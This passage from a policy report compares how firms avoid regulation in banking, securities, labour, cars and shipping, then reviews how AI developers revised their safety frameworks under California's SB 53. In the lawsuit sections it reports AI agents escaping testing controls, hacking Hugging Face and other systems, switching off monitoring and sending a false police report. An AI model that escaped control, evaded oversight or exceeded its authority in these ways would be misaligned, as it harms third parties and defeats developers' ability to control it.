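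3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

Leakage offset about a third of the reduction. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because the estimate leaves out loans from abroad and money companies raised by selling bonds.

Regulated banks lost business, and borrowers who couldn't switch to a branch were also worse off. The study doesn't measure whether regulated banks became less careful in choosing borrowers or managing risk, but it shows that they kept adjusting to the requirement while branches took some of their customers. In a preliminary test, regulated banks did not respond significantly to changes in one another's requirements. Aiyar and colleagues think branches were better placed than other regulated banks to take the business because branches had lower requirements.

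Some banking groups had both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain. Preliminary results suggested that when the subsidiary's requirement rose, these groups moved loans from it to the branch, and that their branches picked up more business than unrelated branches did. The same company could comply with the rule in one part of its business and avoid it in another.

Regulators agreed on a remedy in the international rules called Basel III. If a country raises a certain capital buffer to restrain a lending boom, other countries apply the increase to their own banks' lending there. The same researchers' follow-up, *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied* (2014), concluded that regulators would need this kind of cooperation to stop foreign branches from undercutting domestic banks. Its data end before Basel III, so they show why the agreement was needed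 but not how well it worked.

### Companies that stay small

After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires managers to assess the company's controls over its financial reports, and an outside auditor to check that assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies whose public float, the market value of shares that insiders don't hold, was below $75 million.

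In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008) tested whether companies stayed small to keep the exemption. Using 6,946 yearly observations from before and after the act, they compared exempt companies with companies of fairly similar size that had already crossed the threshold and couldn't easily go back. After the act, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below the threshold the following year, relative to the comparison group.

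Companies stayed exempt partly by growing less. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. The SEC measured the float, the market value of outsiders' shares, on one day a year, at the end of a company's second financial quarter. Companies could therefore also lower it by depressing their share price around that day. Exempt companies disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings in that quarter.

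Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, found a more modest effect in a much larger set of company filings from 1993 to 2015. He estimated how many companies would normally have a float between $66 million and $75 million, and compared that with the number that did. He found no excess before the act. From 2003 to 2015 he found 151 more observations than the 1,121 he expected, an excess of about 13%, nearly all of it before 2010. The excess almost disappeared just as Congress made the exemption permanent, when staying small should have become more valuable. The audits may have become cheaper, or companies may have found it too costly to hold their float down. Dharmapala can't rule out the second explanation, but he doubts widespread claims that the rules are a heavy burden.

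GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that complying with the act cost non-exempt companies 19% more than exempt companies in a sample of 96. The sample was too small to represent all companies. The smaller companies paid more relative to their size.

French companies face a similar threshold at 50 employees. A company that reaches it must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but they found unusually many firms just below 50 employees and unusually few just above. They put this pattern into a model of the whole economy and estimated that the duties cost a firm above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

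In the main estimate, the rules cost France 3.4% of its national income, mostly because wages couldn't fall enough to offset the extra cost and some people lost work. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3%. In the model, workers bear most of the cost, large firms bear some, and small firms gain because they can hire at lower wages without taking on the duties.

Some firms that report fewer than 50 employees may have more. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, found that a significant proportion of companies deliberately report too few staff. That would be evasion rather than lawful avoidance. If a firm of 60 people reports 49, no jobs are lost, but its workers go without a works council. IPP's *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, a summary of the research, therefore urges caution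 about cost estimates that assume companies comply at 50, and calls for more direct checks. Garicano and colleagues report that their results hold when they allow for some evasion.

The American and French studies clearly show that companies avoided rules, but they don't measure how this affected careful firms. None of them examines whether companies above the threshold let their financial controls or working conditions get worse because competitors below it had fewer duties.

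### Where strict rules spread

Strict rules in one place have sometimes raised standards elsewhere. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, called this the "California effect" in his book *Trading Up* (1995). California regulated car emissions before the federal government did, and Congress let it keep stricter limits. Carmakers wanted to sell cars in California, so they built cars that met those limits. Congress later let other states copy California's rules, and in 1990 it raised the national standards towards California's level.

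Vogel also describes careful firms that asked for more regulation. In the 1980s, German carmakers that sold many cars in America already equipped those cars to meet American emissions limits. They supported stricter limits in Europe, while French and Italian rivals that mostly sold small cars at home opposed them. Complying with a strict rule in one market thus gave companies a reason to want it elsewhere. However, Volkswagen was one of those German companies and later cheated on emissions limits, so a company's support for a standard does not guarantee that it will comply.

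California's influence also depends on federal permission. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that withdrew it for the state's newest vehicle rules.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, described a similar "Brussels effect" in 2012 and later in a book. She argues that a government's rules spread abroad if the government has a large market, the expertise to regulate it and the political will to be strict. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to make one version for the world than several. For example, the EU required phones sold from the end of 2024 to have a common charging port, and Apple switched its iPhones to that port worldwide in 2023. Bradford argues that rules on capital spread less easily because investors can move it, which is consistent with the leakage from British banks.

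Vogel and Bradford rely mainly on histories of particular rules, which can explain how standards rise but not how often they do. Companies can also sell different versions of a product in different markets. GovAI counted delayed European launches of AI models, which are examples of the Brussels effect failing, at least for a while.

### Inspectors in the ports

One of the oldest ways to avoid a safety rule is to register a ship in a country that rarely checks. A ship flies the flag of the country where it is registered and follows that country's rules, and that country is responsible for enforcing international safety standards on it. When a rival registers in a country that rarely checks, a careful owner pays for repairs that the rival skips, much as critics fear will happen in AI.

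In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships that called at their ports. Inspectors can hold a ship until the owner fixes serious faults, and the authorities can ban repeat offenders from the region's ports. They apply the international standards even to ships from countries that never accepted them, so an owner can't avoid the standards in those ports by registering a ship in such a country.

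Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied inspections by Sweden's maritime authority from 1996 to 2001. They estimated that the number of faults found on a ship fell by roughly 60% between one inspection and the next. Some of that drop may be chance, since a ship inspected on an unusually bad day will usually look better at the next one.

Since 2011 the port authorities have also reduced compliance costs for careful owners by inspecting ships with good records every two to three years, compared with about every six months for the riskiest ships. Nobody has shown that this leads good owners to exceed the standard, but it gives them a commercial reason to stay well above the minimum. Owners can still send their worst ships elsewhere. Many of the old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil, for example, don't call at EU ports.

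### Why some rules leaked and others spread

Rules held up better where the government controlled something that companies needed and couldn't get elsewhere. A carmaker can't reach California's drivers without selling in California, and a ship with cargo for Rotterdam has to dock there. The British rule on bank capital was easier to avoid, because local branches of foreign banks could lend to the same customers without following it.

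Control over a market isn't enough if companies can fake compliance. Volkswagen kept selling cars in California that met the emissions limits only in the laboratory. Port inspections are harder to fake than the old European fuel test because inspectors board the ship that is in use, while carmakers could prepare a special car for the test. Measuring a company's share price on one day a year gives the company a similar chance to prepare.

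A rule's effect also depends on whether a company can confine its compliance to one place. Apple would have gained little by making two kinds of iPhone, but a bank could easily book a loan through a different office.

| Case | Number of firms | Pace of change | Can outsiders measure the result? | Effect on careful firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light trucks | Few large ones | Slow | Yes | Not measured |
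| European fuel test | Few large ones | Slow | Yes, with data from the road | Not measured; all major brands had a growing gap |
| Volkswagen | Few large ones | Slow | Yes, with portable equipment | Not measured; some rivals appear to have complied |
| British bank capital | 277 banks and branches | Moderate | Capital, yes; risk, less easily | They lost business; standards not measured |
| American audit threshold | Thousands | Slow | Only partly | Not measured |
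| French threshold | Thousands | Slow | Yes, but firms report their own numbers | Higher costs; standards not measured |
| Ships | Thousands | Slow | Yes, by boarding | Fewer inspections; extra effort not measured |
| Frontier AI | Five to eight under SB 53, by Brookings' estimate | Very fast | Rarely, for catastrophic risk | Disputed |

These studies support the critics' claim that companies avoid costly rules, and the banking study shows that business can move to firms outside the rule. They don't show whether careful companies then lower their standards, which is the last step in the critics' argument, because none of them tracked those standards before and after rivals found a way around a rule. Volkswagen's rivals and the regulated banks are weak evidence against that step, since they seem to have kept complying while they lost customers.

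Frontier AI looks most like the car industry in its small number of firms. A regulator can monitor eight developers far more closely than the French state can check the headcount of every company with about 50 employees. The largest developers also want American and European customers, which gives those governments the kind of leverage California had over carmakers. Banking groups could avoid rules by moving loans to a branch, but a large AI developer can't escape SB 53's main duties by splitting itself up, because the law counts the revenue of its affiliates.

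How far strict AI rules spread will depend partly on what they cover. A company can switch off a feature in Europe and leave it on in America. It would find it much harder to protect its model weights well in one place and poorly in another, because a thief needs only one copy. Safety testing before release also produces results that apply everywhere. A strict rule on security or testing is therefore more likely to raise standards worldwide than a rule on how a product treats its users.

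Frontier AI compares worst with other industries on measurement. Developers run many of their own tests, as carmakers once prepared their own test cars. But a Dutch driver's fuel card showed within a few weeks how much fuel a car really used. There is no similar record for catastrophic risk, because a model may appear safe in millions of conversations and still help with one attack. The closest equivalent is reports of near misses, such as the break-ins of summer 2026, but companies often learn of near misses before anyone else does.

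AI changes faster than cars do, which makes this harder. Europe began using its better fuel test in 2017, ten years after it announced the carbon limit, but cars still worked much as they had in 2007. A ten-year delay ending in 2026 would have started before OpenAI trained its first GPT model.

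## How AI companies' promises have fared with and without a law behind them

Researchers who studied cars, banks and ships rarely tracked how a careful company's standards changed after a law took effect. AI companies' standards are better documented because the companies have published safety promises since 2023. Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks.

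### The White House and Seoul pledges

Sixteen companies eventually signed the voluntary commitments that the White House launched in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly done to keep them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%. The companies with the most advanced models generally did better than the rest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the six members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, all scored at least 60%.

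Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. Some of the eleven may have had good security but not disclosed it, since a detailed description of defences can help a thief. The researchers could count only what companies disclosed, and the White House had created no way to check the rest. It had also worded many commitments so vaguely that it was unclear what a company had to do to keep them.

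The pledge companies made in Seoul in May 2024 was easier to check, because it required them to publish a safety framework by February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counted twelve companies that had done so. Sixteen had signed at the summit, so at least four missed the deadline.

The companies also promised at Seoul to stop work on a model whose risks exceed limits set in advance, a promise that depends on how well they define those limits. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many limits depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions. Nobody outside the company can tell when it has reached such a limit, so it can hardly be caught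 breaking its promise to stop.

Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard, and they graded documents, so a company may do more or less than it promises in its framework. But a company that adopted the best practice from every other framework would score 54%, so most companies could promise much more without inventing anything new. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and a company that combined the best practices would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

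OpenAI's 83% and Anthropic's 34% are the highest scores in their respective studies. The two results are compatible because a company can keep most of its promises and still have promised little. SB 53 enforces companies' own frameworks, so it can make their promises more reliable without making them more demanding.

### Holding back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some of their work in 2026, although no law explicitly required it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused further training and testing in which its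 most capable models could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

These decisions probably cost the companies far more than writing a framework. They also fit the record of Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. An AI agent that escapes from a test can damage the company's own systems and reputation, so the company has a selfish reason to prevent it. The pauses are weaker evidence of how companies would treat a risk that falls almost entirely on other people.

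The reported reasons for the pauses concern safety, but legal pressure was growing at the same time. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop the kind of cybersecurity test that had led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's August pause applied to training models for release, not to those tests, so it doesn't look like a direct response to the letter. By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, California had opened a formal investigation into the attack. A company under investigation has a legal reason as well as a safety reason not to release a model that exceeds its instructions. No public evidence shows how much each reason influenced OpenAI.

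SB 53 may also have played a part. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* to have safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level. In September, it placed GPT-6 Astra at that level for cybersecurity. Continuing to train similar models without adequate safeguards might have broken the framework and therefore the law, so the later pauses may have been less voluntary than they look.

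### How companies rewrote their promises

The best evidence on written promises is Zhu's study of revised safety frameworks, which found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions in detail.

The comparison worked as follows:

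1. Zhu listed every commitment in the older version, including weak ones such as "we may consider".
2. Each commitment was matched with its counterpart in the newer version, if it had one.
3. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what it would disclose or what would follow from a bad result.
4. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

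Six examples show what the changes looked like.

| Company and date of new version | Earlier promise | Newer version | Did the company's account identify the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause training or delay release if safety measures fall behind | Act promptly to reduce the risk until the measures are ready | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Continue to give outside researchers and governments access for testing | Use outside evaluators at OpenAI's discretion | No |
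| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Treat a model as dangerous if it greatly speeds up AI progress, for example doubling it | The same, without the number | Partly |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | Partly |
| Meta, 2026 | Don't release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Yes |
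| xAI, June 2026 | Release a model only if it is dishonest less than half the time on a particular test | Apply general criteria for acceptable risk | xAI published no account |

OpenAI's change matters much more than Meta's, because outside testers could otherwise find problems that OpenAI's own staff missed. Under its older framework, Meta was also supposed to reduce a high risk to a moderate one, so the new rule may change few decisions.

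The 75% figure also leaves out new promises. Zhu counted 173 commitments that had no counterpart in the older version. If we include them, only about 48% of all material changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. New commitments aren't necessarily as valuable as the old ones, but companies were adding to their frameworks as well as loosening them. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% figure falls to 70%.

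Companies were more open about strengthening their commitments than about weakening them. Their accounts failed to fully identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the weakened commitments, because the writers may just have been most eager to describe what was added.

Zhu also split the revisions at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. Companies' accounts failed to fully identify 60% of material changes before that date and 67% after it. Over the same periods, the share of traced changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%. The first comparison rests on three revisions before the law and five after it, which Zhu warns are too few to show what the law caused.

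The second comparison depends heavily on Anthropic, whose two traced revisions account for 103 of the 230 weakened commitments. Without Anthropic, the share of changes that weakened a commitment falls from 76% to 60%. Critics of the law would predict the opposite, but the numbers are small and the split between before and after the law is imprecise. Companies had three months to prepare for SB 53 after Newsom signed it, and the EU's duties already applied to new models. xAI published a new framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, so Zhu counts it as written before the law.

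The figures better show the limits of SB 53's rule on revisions. A company must publish a justification after a material modification to its framework, but it can explain the change in general terms without listing the promises it removed. Zhu found no explanation of xAI's June 2026 revision, which changed or added 44 commitments. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the act doesn't define a material modification.

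### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in two stages, the first before SB 53 existed. Its original 2023 policy committed it to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. The October 2024 version let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve temporary measures instead, if these gave the same level of assurance. California then had no frontier AI law, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 two weeks earlier.

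Anthropic retained a narrower promise. If a model in training turned out to need stronger security than the company had, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place, and in some circumstances it would delete the model's weights. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped both commitments. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one like it, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

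Anthropic said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and that the whole industry would have to address the remaining risks together. It added 26 commitments. One of them, to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, replaced a rule to reassess its models after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of further refinement. But of the 60 existing commitments that Zhu found had changed, 56 became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

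Anthropic was open about the pause but less open about security audits. The old policy included plans for independent checks of its assumptions about attackers, an audit of whether its security controls worked, and regular break-in attempts by outside experts. Version 3.0 omits these plans. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53, has a shorter passage saying that the company regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. According to Zhu, Anthropic's account of the revision never connects the removed plans to this passage.

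The change could help or harm security. The commitment lost most of its detail, but it is now in a document that California can enforce. The state could bring a case over a missing audit more easily than under the old policy, but it would also be easier for Anthropic to argue that what it had done was enough.

Anthropic can still revise its legally enforceable compliance framework. In July 2026, it changed the framework's threshold for automated AI research to match a change it had just made to its voluntary policy.

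Months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Companies may therefore show restraint without a written promise. But without one, people outside Anthropic can't count on it to do the same next time, which is the main reason to want a promise.

### The first dispute under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at the "High" level for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. Nolan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's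 claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It argued that the safeguards are necessary only if a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the safety report published with the model.

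The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked such autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model already had the highest scores of any model in tests of it. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group, also rejected the claim that the wording was unclear. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding appears to have followed.

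OpenAI's defence shows how vague wording can protect a company once its framework has legal force. If the framework had said plainly that the safeguards applied to every "High" model, OpenAI would have had to add them, delay the release or publish a change to the framework. Instead, it could explain its interpretation in a report released with the model. Stelling and colleagues had already noted that it was legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework.

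Still, the law made the accusation more serious. Under SB 53 the Midas Project could allege an offence with a penalty of up to $1 million, whereas before 2026 it could only have accused OpenAI of breaking its word. OpenAI also had to explain its interpretation in public. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the possible violation was especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

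### The attorneys general and the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face led state officials to turn to older, broader laws. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) lists the fifteen states that wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania. None of these states has passed a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. They warned that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws.

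The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), told OpenAI to preserve its records, including any concerns staff had raised about safeguards, and to protect whistleblowers. It also asked OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. Companies use such tests to find out how dangerous a model is. The request made sense after an escape, but it shows that legal pressure can discourage safety testing as well as carelessness. A company that fears being sued over a test that goes wrong could contain its tests better or run fewer of them.

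California went further. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He said his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic too (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, notified the organisations affected and published its findings (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

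On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but that it broke its own internal policies, removed safeguards during experiments and missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

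The state claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a whole community. The state asks for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match SB 53's maximum for a single violation. It also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Such an order could matter far more than either law's fines.

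OpenAI's spokesperson said the state appeared to be singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* gives this some support, reporting that both OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating many cases in which their agents had hacked into commercial and government systems. But even if the problem is widespread, that isn't a defence against the charge that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards.

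Four days before California sued, four campaign groups filed their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now runs the former xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same state law and asks for court orders. It describes AI agents that tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private groups can therefore try to hold developers accountable under this law, but only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53.

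These cases make it harder to separate promises that have a law behind them from those that don't, because a state can call a public statement about safety misleading even if no AI law mentions it. As with the FTC, a state would find it harder to accuse a company of deception if the company had promised less, but the company could still face a claim over the harm itself.

The suit against OpenAI also gives companies reasons both to be open and to be secretive. The state cites OpenAI's announcement that agents inside the company had switched off monitoring, along with its research on how hard capable models are to supervise, so a cautious lawyer might advise the next company to publish less. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with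 "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Secrecy therefore also carries a legal risk, at least once an investigation has begun.

The attorneys general don't seem to think existing laws are enough. In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to immediately regulate large AI models and their developers, according to the California Department of Justice.

### Why the promises became weaker

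The clearest sign that law weakened a promise comes from Microsoft. It had promised to discuss possible improvements every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve, saying it did so "to align with regulatory obligations". The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. Microsoft had therefore promised more than the legal minimum and then retreated to it, as critics of binding rules predict. Losing one meeting a year is minor compared with dropping a promise to pause.

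xAI's revision of June 2026 may be another example. It replaced a numerical limit on dishonesty with criteria for "systemic risk", a term from the EU's AI Act. The number had been a weak standard, since it allowed a model to be dishonest in almost half of the test's cases, but an outsider could check it. The new wording sounds more like the law and says less about when xAI would hold back a model.

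Most of the larger changes have explanations that don't depend on law. Three leading developers have written competition into their frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 version lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Anthropic's version 3.0 makes a delay depend on the company having a lead over competitors. The first two appeared before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI's appeared before the legislature had passed it. Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure risk against each other, all their standards could decline together.

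Faster progress in AI explains some other changes. Anthropic's old rule counted increases in computing power, which became a less useful signal as companies found other ways to improve their models. Early frameworks also relied on measuring abilities that companies still struggle to test, such as long-range autonomy in OpenAI's case. A company has good reason to drop a test that no longer detects the danger. But faster progress is a reason to review a framework more often, so it can't explain Microsoft's change. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI gave up its firm promise of access for outside researchers.

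Anthropic's explanation is that some early pledges were impractical, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside the company supports it. But the explanation also suits a company that wants more freedom. Anthropic managed to postpone training for six weeks, so a short pause was evidently possible, though an open-ended one while rivals kept going would have hurt the company much more.

Anthropic judged the old pledge unrealistic largely because it would have had to stop while its rivals continued, so the pledge's impracticality is hard to separate from competition. SB 53 didn't change this, since it leaves rivals free to promise less. The law probably didn't cause Anthropic to drop the pledge, but it did little to help the company keep it.

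## Whether rules can be made harder to avoid

Legislators could fix a law like SB 53 instead of dropping it. Some fixes would cost careful companies almost nothing. Audits would cost more, and the best evidence suggests they work poorly when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

### Covering the whole company

A rule that defines what it covers by the technique used gives companies a reason to switch techniques. For example, Yew and colleagues write that when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that the rules didn't cover.

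Compute thresholds have the same weakness. Illinois's SB 315 requires a safety framework only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and distilled it into a smaller one with 4 × 10²⁵, the smaller model would probably be exempt, even if it was nearly as capable and had far more users.

A company-based rule would close this gap by covering everything that a large developer builds. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed such a rule, which would apply to companies based on their spending on AI research and development. A spending threshold can also cover developers that earn too little to meet a revenue threshold. For example, Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product.

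Company-based thresholds would cost careful developers little extra, because they would mostly be extending an existing framework to models they already test. The evidence for these thresholds is indirect, and companies can manipulate them too, as French firms do when they stay at 49 employees to avoid rules that apply at 50. But a developer that needs to spend billions to stay at the frontier can't stay below a spending threshold without falling behind.

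Company-wide rules also suit the risk better than rules for single models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that tests of a single model can mislead, because safety also depends on the company's security and how it makes decisions.

### Internal use and adapted models

Developers can avoid the EU's duties by keeping a model in-house. The EU could prevent this by applying those duties to internal use, as California and Illinois do with theirs. Under SB 315, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of its internal risk assessments every three months. Careful companies already make such assessments, so the main extra work is writing them up and keeping them secure.

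The American laws leave a gap here too. SB 315 lets a developer replace the three-month deadline with another "reasonable schedule". It also defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt and the damage falls short of a catastrophe, an escape counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls and materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not be reportable. Expanding the definition to include serious escapes that hurt nobody would give officials reports of the near misses they most need to learn from.

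Companies that adapt other developers' models are harder to cover with binding rules. In the formal model by Laufer and colleagues, placing duties on both the original developer and the adapter worked best. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat an adapter as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that, so a company can do it without generally being treated as a provider.

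A narrow duty not to weaken safeguards against catastrophic misuse would close this gap and demand little of careful adapters. Requiring full paperwork from every adapter would burden thousands of small firms, which would be much harder to monitor than a handful of developers.

### Listing every change to a framework

Like SB 53, SB 315 lets a company justify a revised framework without saying which promises it dropped. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every change, which would make it harder to weaken promises quietly.

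Zhu's evidence suggests that detail matters more than format. A company's account missed fewer changes when it listed more separate items. Since version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has also published marked-up copies that show every edit. In one of these revisions, which Zhu checked in full, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but the written summaries failed to fully identify two. Developers had also replaced nine files without changing the web address or version label, so a useful duty would have to cover unannounced edits.

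Requiring companies to list changes to their safety promises is probably the easiest fix, because software can produce a marked-up copy in seconds. Readers would still have to work out which edits matter, so a good list would also mark whether each promise became stronger or weaker. The duty wouldn't stop a company from weakening its promises. It could also discourage detailed promises, since a company would have to announce each one it removed. That risk seems worth taking, because a promise that a company can remove unnoticed gives the public little protection.

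### The audit trial in Gujarat

Outside audits can reveal whether a company follows its framework. The best evidence on how to arrange them comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required yearly pollution audits of certain factories since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator.

Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, and an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000.

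Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
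2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come simply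 from using more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance.

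Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by noting that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. The others therefore had less reason to respond to an honest audit. It is also unclear from the trial how much each part of the new system contributed, but reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped.

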